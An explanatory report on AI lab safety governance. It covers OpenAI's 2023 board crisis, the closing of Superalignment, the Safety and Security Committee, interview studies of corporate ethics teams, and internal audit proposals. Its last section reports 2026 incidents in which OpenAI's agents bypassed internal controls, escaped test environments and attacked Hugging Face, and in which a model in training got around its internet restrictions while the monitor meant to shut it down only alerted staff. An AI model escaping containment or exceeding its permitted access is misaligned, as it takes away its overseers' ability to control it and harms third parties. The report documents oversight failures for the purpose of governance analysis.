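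Altman's dismissal lasted four days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, wrote that he deeply regretted taking part. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

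The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. But Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and if they had accepted, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any employees. Many employees also had money at stake, since they held equity in OpenAI and hoped to sell some of it soon.

The board was partly responsible for the failure. It gave a vague explanation to people whose careers depended on the decision, and it hadn't prepared the company's main backers. A detailed account of its concerns might have kept some of the staff on its side, but Microsoft could still have hired the rest. A board also can't consult widely about dismissing a popular chief executive without alerting him.

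### What the review found

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024, when Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined it.

According to the summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had lost trust in him, and they rushed the decision without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. They did not expect it to destabilise the company. The summary also says they weren't acting on concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

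Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against Altman, sounded much less reassured. *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes their joint statement: "Deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

OpenAI did not publish the review itself. OODA Loop (2024) relayed that the lawyers had submitted a report, but according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found in 2026 that the review had produced no written report. If that is right, the summary can't be checked against a fuller account. The directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which gives outsiders a reason to want more than a summary, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

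The New Yorker article, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and on Dario Amodei's notes. One memo starts with a list of things that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of", and the first item is "Lying". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the two reporters' description of the memos and notes as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors had taken them as proof that Altman shouldn't hold the job.

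These documents make the dismissal look less impulsive than it did in 2023, since at least one director had put a case in writing. They also complicate the finding that product safety wasn't the issue, because the accusations against Altman included deceiving the board about safety procedures. A director might think every existing product was safe and still conclude that the board couldn't oversee future ones if the chief executive misled it. In that case, the dispute was about both trust, as WilmerHale found, and safety.

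Sutskever, like Amodei, later founded a competitor of OpenAI, so his memos aren't a neutral record either. Tech Brew quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### How Superalignment ended

Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, though he didn't formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Leike resigned a few days later. OpenAI then told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was closing the team ten months into its planned four years and moving them to other jobs.

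Leike explained his departure publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic.

Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20%. His six sources were all anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or equity. The team received much less computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

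The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Neither report appears to rely on the other for its sources, and Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name. OpenAI could have answered with its own figure. The sources disagreed about whether the fight over Altman caused the shortage. Five said it got worse after the fight, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had been there from the beginning.

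Because the schedule was vague, OpenAI could argue that it had promised the computing power over four years and might deliver most of it later. That became hard to defend once it had closed the team. The weak-to-strong experiment is also a poor measure of what the team needed, because it can be run with any pair of models, including ones that need little computing power. Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power had held back more ambitious projects.

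Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach of rigorous testing, strong security and a tight feedback loop, with more weight on models the company was developing than on theories about distant ones. There is a reasonable case for this approach, and Amodei had made a similar one in 2017, when he said he distrusted research without feedback. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it expected some problems to appear only in systems that people could no longer judge, and testing current models doesn't address those problems. Altman and Brockman also didn't say what had happened to the 20% of compute promised to Superalignment.

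Others who left that year included John Schulman, a co-founder, who joined Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Meyer also reported, citing people familiar with the launch, that staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May.

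### The price of speaking

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. This was one reason former employees had said so little. OpenAI told them they would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign. They could also lose it if they signed and then broke the agreement.

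Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting its paperwork. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though an executive can sign papers without reading every clause. OpenAI soon told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

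The clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it. Equity often made up most of what an employee had earned, and few people would risk losing it to find out whether the threat was serious. This also limits what anyone can conclude from departures before May 2024, because someone who left without complaint might have had none or might have signed the agreement.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of those stayed anonymous. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet against any law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

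- Companies should not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risks, or take away money from people who make it.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

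OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. It had announced the hotline in March, together with the results of the WilmerHale review. But the hotline was the company's own, and the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company. The fourth principle is the most contentious, because a company has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, some of which could help an attacker, and employees may misjudge when the internal channels have failed.

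### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, later led a team called AGI Readiness. He advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world could cope with increasingly capable AI. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would divide his team among other teams. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and some of its projects moved to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam.

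In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave three main reasons for leaving. He wanted more time and freedom to publish, since OpenAI had become so prominent that its reviews kept him from writing on subjects he cared about. He wanted to be, and to appear, less biased. And he had already told the executives and the board what he thought the company lacked, so he expected to do more good from outside.

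He said that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the rest of the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Whether the company would be ready in time was a separate question, which he said depended on its safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

Unlike Leike, Brundage didn't accuse OpenAI of putting products first. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write them, and he still encouraged most people to work there. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his independent work and was confident he would raise the quality of policymaking. OpenAI also offered him money, computing credits and early access to models, but he hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

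Meyer suspected that Brundage had other reasons for leaving. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired experienced political staff above or alongside him, and losing his economists might have finally prompted him to go. Brundage's post doesn't mention this, and he didn't immediately reply to Meyer's questions. Even without Meyer's explanation, Brundage's own account contains a criticism of the arrangement, since he had worked directly with the people who ran OpenAI, had told them where the gaps were, and still thought he could influence AI more by leaving.

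In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI described existential safety, or preventing AI from destroying humanity, as one of its most important problems. When The New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI researchers who worked on it, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Staff may well have been doing such work under other names.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's criticism. Altman was one of its first members, which meant he helped to oversee his own decisions. The committee first spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. In September the company removed Altman and made the committee a permanent oversight body, with the power to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The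 other members were D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency.

This gave OpenAI a review body with a veto, a power that Superalignment and AGI Readiness never had. The committee didn't depend on the chief executive for its budget, and Kolter knew enough about machine learning to question the test results. But its members were still directors of OpenAI, and they relied on the company's staff to tell them what a model could do.

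The committee's position became uncertain when OpenAI wanted to change its legal form. In December 2024 the company proposed that the nonprofit give up control. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both had a say because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and attorneys general protect charities' assets.

The restructuring went through on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, so investors' returns no longer had a cap. In return for letting it proceed, the two attorneys general obtained several promises about safety:

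- The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, so the company can't abolish it.
- It can review how the company develops and releases models, require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, and can attend the company board's meetings as an observer.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

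The second promise closes a gap in the Preparedness Framework by letting the committee stop a model without proving that it has crossed a threshold. The committee could do this if a model passed every test but still worried its members, perhaps because the tests were poor. The agreements also gave two public officials an interest in the committee's survival, whereas in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had been responsible for defending the old board.

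Stopping a model's release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Staff who would leave with Altman might accept a delay of a few months, and investors could still expect their money back. The committee therefore has a better chance of using its power than the directors had in 2023, although a long delay would be harder to impose if competitors were close. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until the company put safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality.

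The two boards were barely separate. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. To halt a launch, he would need support from D'Angelo, Seligman or Nakasone, all of whom also oversaw the company planning the launch.

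## What researchers learned about internal ethics and safety teams, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but most safety and ethics staff at technology companies have never had that power. Between 2019 and 2023, three groups of researchers published interviews with such staff about how they worked without it. The interviewees mostly worked on fairness, privacy and other present-day harms rather than AGI, but like a lab's safety or policy team, they had to tell colleagues that something those colleagues wanted to launch might hurt people.

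### Three interview studies

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who had made ethics their job or their personal mission. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Many struggled to say how their employer defined ethics or which department should handle it.

The researchers thought these staff were working against three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that the most talented people can handle any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market will reward the best solution. Ethics staff often shared some of these beliefs. They produced checklists and bias-testing software. Engineers were willing to use these tools, but ticking the boxes could make people think they had dealt with ethics.

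Metcalf and colleagues also worried that companies learn mostly from one another's public scandals and the gestures that follow, because firms rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. One interviewee wanted to start a "race to the top" on ethics, a phrase Anthropic's founders also used for their strategy. The researchers' concern suggests a weakness in that strategy, since competitors can copy a published policy without copying the decisions that make it work.

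*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) drew on 26 interviews from late 2019 with staff at 19 organisations. Fourteen interviewees worked alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models about to go into use.

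For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees said product teams were generally friendly and willing to help, but often didn't act on the advice they were given. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about this work. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

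The samples were small, recruited partly through personal recommendations, and mostly give one side. None of the researchers checked whether the warnings that product teams ignored were correct. But the three studies reached similar conclusions from separate rounds of interviews, and one of the few interviewees from outside ethics work unintentionally supported them. He was a director at a large company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, yet he told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because ethical problems rarely came up.

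### Why launch dates won

Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget. Ethics staff who wanted to replace a biased dataset or spend a week testing a model often had to persuade a product manager to pay for it. Executives set launch dates, partly to impress investors, and judged managers on meeting those dates and improving figures such as revenue or user numbers.

Teams also tended to ask for advice late, after they had trained the model. They could easily adopt a different approach if ethics staff suggested it at the design stage, but changing course a few weeks before launch meant missing the date. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support her team in delaying someone's product.

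The benefit of a delay was hard to prove, because a company can count the revenue it loses by waiting but not the harm it avoids. One intern had to look for evidence that his employer would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who tried fairness tests asked for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give them one.

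That left staff to rely on persuasion. One man found out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results to it. A woman who had worked at several companies rarely said "ethics" or "fairness" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Dario Amodei had tried much the same approach with sceptical colleagues at OpenAI. The approach can work, but it depends on personal contacts that a reorganisation can break, as with the intern, who had three bosses in three months.

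A few of the interviewees worked at companies with a formal process, and they mostly liked it. Every project began with an impact assessment, and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held to discuss their early findings, several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without anyone overruling them. With a veto, staff can be effective without being popular, but a committee that first sees a product just before launch will still face pressure to approve it.

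### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The best-known disputes of this period were at companies whose main purpose is commercial. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI group and helped write *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposed a way for companies to audit their own algorithms. In November 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying and left in early December. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored relevant work.

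Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk people from marginalised groups take when they do this work.

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer had a recording of a meeting at which an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said its overall investment in such work was growing.

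That November, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to generative AI products. Meta said this would bring them closer to product development. Google gave a similar reason in 2024 for moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind. The argument is reasonable, since ethics staff had complained that product teams consulted them too late. But after such a move, ethics staff may report to a manager whose launch they would have to delay.

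### Whether a long-run mission helped

OpenAI and Anthropic were almost certainly too small to be among the companies in the 2019 and 2023 studies, so any comparison has to rely on the public record. Much of that record resembles what the studies found. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power, and the company later broke up both that team and AGI Readiness. Almost any of the ethics staff in these studies could have made Jan Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to products.

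A long-term AI mission gave safety staff some advantages. They could talk about safety openly, and some of their work, such as training models on human feedback, also improved the product. Leike's team could point to a public promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and journalists could check with sources whether the company kept it, while Microsoft's ethics staff had only general principles to cite. Unhappy staff could also move to a competitor with a similar mission, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic.

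The mission made the most difference where it had legal force. Two attorneys general could insist that OpenAI keep its safety committee, but nobody had similar power to stop Microsoft from cutting its team.

The clearest case of a lab putting safety ahead of a launch date is Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude in 2022. But Amodei made that decision as chief executive, so it shows what a leader who believes in the mission can do. It is weak evidence of how a safety team would fare against a leader who wants to launch.

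### Three lines of defence

Banks have a standard way to decide who is responsible for which risks. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted it for AI companies. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, divided the work like this:

| Line | Who is in it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product managers, up to the executive in charge | Build and release AI systems, and manage the risks |
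| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Advise the builders, and challenge how they manage risk |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check independently that everyone else is doing this properly, and report to the board |

Technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do the second line's work, but Schuett thought companies should arguably avoid giving it to them. He noted that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. The drawback of his advice is that at an AI lab, those teams may be the only people outside the product group who understand the models well enough to challenge that group.

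Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 June, and the main worry is that it could help with cyberattacks. The decision might go as follows:

1. The product lead's team adds a filter and tries it on 1,000 dangerous requests. It blocks 970, so the lead proposes going ahead.
2. Risk staff notice that all the requests were plainly worded. They disguise 200 of them, and the filter blocks only 120. They recommend a delay, and the product lead disagrees.
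3. The chief risk officer takes the dispute to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The chief executive wants to launch on time and fix the filter within a month.
4. Internal auditors examine the records of this launch and the previous four. They find that risk staff usually get a model about nine days before release. Managers overruled them on three of the earlier launches and made the promised repairs after only one.
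5. The auditors report this to the board, which can order a delay. It can also require the lab to give risk staff every new model six weeks before launch.

The risk staff found a fault in one filter, while the auditors found that the lab habitually launched before fixing faults and often failed to fix them afterwards. The board could act on the auditors' finding even if it came too late for the June release. This matters because people in other industries often complain that internal auditors step in too late.

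The example also shows where the system can fail. Risk staff may see only what the product team chooses to show them, and the product lead has an incentive to pick easy tests. With so many people involved, each may assume that somebody else is handling a given risk. Schuett acknowledged these criticisms but thought a company could reduce the problems by setting up the system well.

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines system reduces risk, and it had failed to prevent some past scandals. Yet in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. There was better evidence for internal audit on its own, including studies that linked it to stronger controls and less fraud.

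### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett (2023) developed the audit proposal further in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information about the company, including how well those executives manage risk. An internal audit team is part of the company but independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board.

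OpenAI's board could have used an audit team in 2023. One accusation against Sam Altman was that he had misled directors about safety procedures. An auditor could have compared what he told them with the company's records. The directors would then have had either evidence to show the staff or a reason to drop the accusation.

Schuett also thought internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He warned that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that the results depend on how well the auditors spot weak practices. He thought outside auditors should supplement internal ones rather than replace them, since outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them unpublished research, and they usually examine a company at only one point in time.

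Auditors also need access. Internal auditors in finance can typically see any records and speak to any staff they need, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. An AI lab would have to give its auditors similar access to its test results and training records, while still protecting its models from theft.

Few people know both auditing and AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how a lab could ease this shortage by keeping its own small audit team and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits. The lab's team would decide what to examine and report to the board, while the specialists would supply technical knowledge and make the results more credible.

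*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialised audit team for any government-led effort to build AGI. One option would be an inspector general like those who audit American federal agencies.

A company can also set up an ethics board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, identified five choices:

- what the board is responsible for
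- its legal structure
- who sits on it
- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company
- what resources it has

A board can do well on some of these and still achieve little. DeepMind's ethics board reportedly had a contract giving it control of AGI, but later accounts mention only one meeting. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can make binding decisions but depends on company staff for information. An audit team reporting to the committee would give it another source.

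### What 51 experts wanted from the labs

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists what labs ought to do. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 people from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The respondents rated 50 statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The average was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. These are some of the average scores:

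| What a lab should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 |
| Pay outsiders to attack a model and find its faults | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model is dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Have a risk committee on the board | 1.4 |
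| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine models before release | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Tell other labs before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

The respondents supported testing models more strongly than changing who oversees the company. Unfamiliarity may partly explain this, since a quarter of them answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management, a standard approach in other industries.

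Lab staff gave higher scores overall than academics or people in civil society. But they rated pausing dangerous development at 1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, and telling a government before a release at 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. They also gave more support than the others to letting rival researchers examine their models, so self-interest may not explain the lower scores. None of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, because the groups were so small.

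The sample leaned heavily towards people already involved in AI safety. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and admitted they had probably favoured experts they knew. About half of the respondents worked at labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, while none gave OpenAI as their employer. The researchers thought later surveys should include more people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

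The statements were also general, which probably made them easier to agree with. A lab employee can agree that labs should commission outside audits without saying how much access auditors should get or whether a bad result should stop a launch. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in this circle approved of these practices in principle, but weak evidence of what they would accept when a release was at stake.

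### Which designs the labs have adopted

Labs have widely adopted the most popular practices. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish safety policies based on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned tests from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models but doesn't consider itself an auditor. Pausing has fared worse, since in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

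In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the labs had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. OpenAI set up a board safety committee in 2024, and Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee by the time the company went public in 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does some of a chief risk officer's work, but also decides with the chief executive whether a model can go ahead. Under the three-lines model, the person who challenges a release shouldn't also approve it.

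OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council do work similar to that of the second line of defence in risk management, but neither is very independent of management.

Internal audit has made the least visible progress. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an audit team, but Schuett wrote in 2022 that such teams at big technology companies often neglected the risks AI posed to society. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* was still setting out options for staffing an audit team at a lab.

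Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the staff's criticisms of each risk report. This makes it harder for executives to hide a disagreement, but the criticisms arrive after the executives have decided whether to go ahead, and the staff who write them work for those executives.

The slow progress is more likely due to a conflict of interest than to competition. The executives best placed to set up an audit team are the people whose work it would examine, whereas the team would cost a lab much less than a pause and would give competitors little advantage.

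## Safety teams in 2026: mergers, incidents, resignations and dismissals

In 2026 OpenAI put its safety staff under the executives who ran its research, whereas an internal audit team would work separately from the managers whose decisions it checked. That summer OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, attacked another company. Investigators, journalists and departing staff then revealed much about how OpenAI had handled warnings.

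### Safety joins research

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February, after about 16 months. Josh Achiam, who had led the team, was chief futurist when he left the company in July.

A larger change came that month, when the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted the new reporting line as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

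In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, at the end of July (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in other teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

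OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report the next day, but the newspaper didn't withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

Both accounts describe senior staff who each handle one subject, but they differ over whether those people still form a team. Preparedness used to cover every kind of catastrophic risk in one monthly report. If Jain's staff still produce a similar report, little may have changed apart from the organisation chart. Otherwise, each specialist may judge a model acceptable in one area while nobody below Jain considers the risks together.

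In November OpenAI also ended its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into Chen's core research group, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. The company said this would speed up the work. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to safety, because a robotics team, unlike a safety team, has no duty to object to what the rest of the department is doing.

### Whether safety staff should work apart

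Safety staff who belong to the research department can learn of a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easier to fix. Some problems also begin in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, partly blamed the company's 2026 incidents on "sloppy model training practices" in a New York Times article, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The people who run training have to correct those practices, and an executive in charge of both them and the safety staff can order a change without negotiating with another department.

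The drawback is that the same executive has to deliver better models and also judge whether they are safe enough. If a safety test goes badly a week before a launch, separate heads of research and safety will probably disagree, and someone above them will have to hear the argument. In a merged department, one person may settle the argument, and the board may never learn about it.

A disagreement over outside investigators that summer illustrates the problem. OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators at METR look into the July attack. Glaese wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property hidden from outsiders, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Both concerns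 were reasonable, but the safety teams reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for protecting the research secrets.

OpenAI's agents had been probing the target of the July attack since May, when Heidecke still ran Safety Systems. The merger therefore did not cause the attack, and a separate safety organisation had missed the signs too. OpenAI also kept two bodies that can question Glaese's decisions, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Both rely on staff for information, so the merger is easier to defend if some people who understand the models can still take a disagreement to the committee without first asking the head of research.

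### Warnings before the July attack

The attack targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and coordinated their actions. It published a technical report in August. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, before the attack, OpenAI staff had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

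Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that the agents had shown an interest in Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He told Reuters that catching this then could have prevented the much larger attack in July. Two outside experts thought his findings matched the agents' known behaviour, though nobody found evidence that the May activity had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that researchers who had seen the evidence thought the activity went beyond OpenAI's description. The company had already conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have prompted an earlier response.

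OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The actual number is harder to know because the known total depends partly on what outsiders happened to notice.

Months before the attack, two employees told top executives in emails that the New York Times saw that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, told the newspaper that OpenAI took all safety and security reports seriously and had internal channels for making them.

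Ethics staff at other companies had described something similar in interviews, but this is better evidence than most of their accounts because the newspaper saw the messages. The two employees used internal channels and reached people with the power to act, but had no way to make anyone choose the safeguard over the schedule.

It is less certain that following the employees' advice would have prevented the attack. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events, had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Thirty hours would have been enough time for someone to intervene. But OpenAI introduced those monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and a replay is an easier test than an incident nobody has seen before. Better monitoring would probably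 have helped, but nobody has shown that the measures the employees wanted would have been enough.

People outside the safety teams seem to have been responsible for security. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. If so, safety researchers could study why a model might try to escape, but other people decided how securely to contain it.

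Reuters reported further complaints in November, summarised in the Romanian Mediafax article *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board for years about weak internal security. Too many employees could read technical documents unrelated to their work, and researchers often changed internal testing tools without a careful security check. OpenAI answered that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

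OpenAI also reassigned about a quarter of the engineers who looked after its production systems to security infrastructure in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. If that figure is right, it suggests that the company had assigned too few people to security before, though firms often move staff in an emergency even when their normal staffing was sensible.

### The pauses in training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning aimed at products for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, a September post about its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

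The second interruption was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) also describes the episode. Within days OpenAI said it was pausing nearly all training, testing and use of software tools for its most capable models, and that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

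These pauses are some of the best evidence so far that OpenAI will accept a commercial cost for safety. An idle training run wastes expensive computing power and gives competitors time to catch up. When former employees accused OpenAI of carelessness that autumn, the company could truthfully reply that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down".

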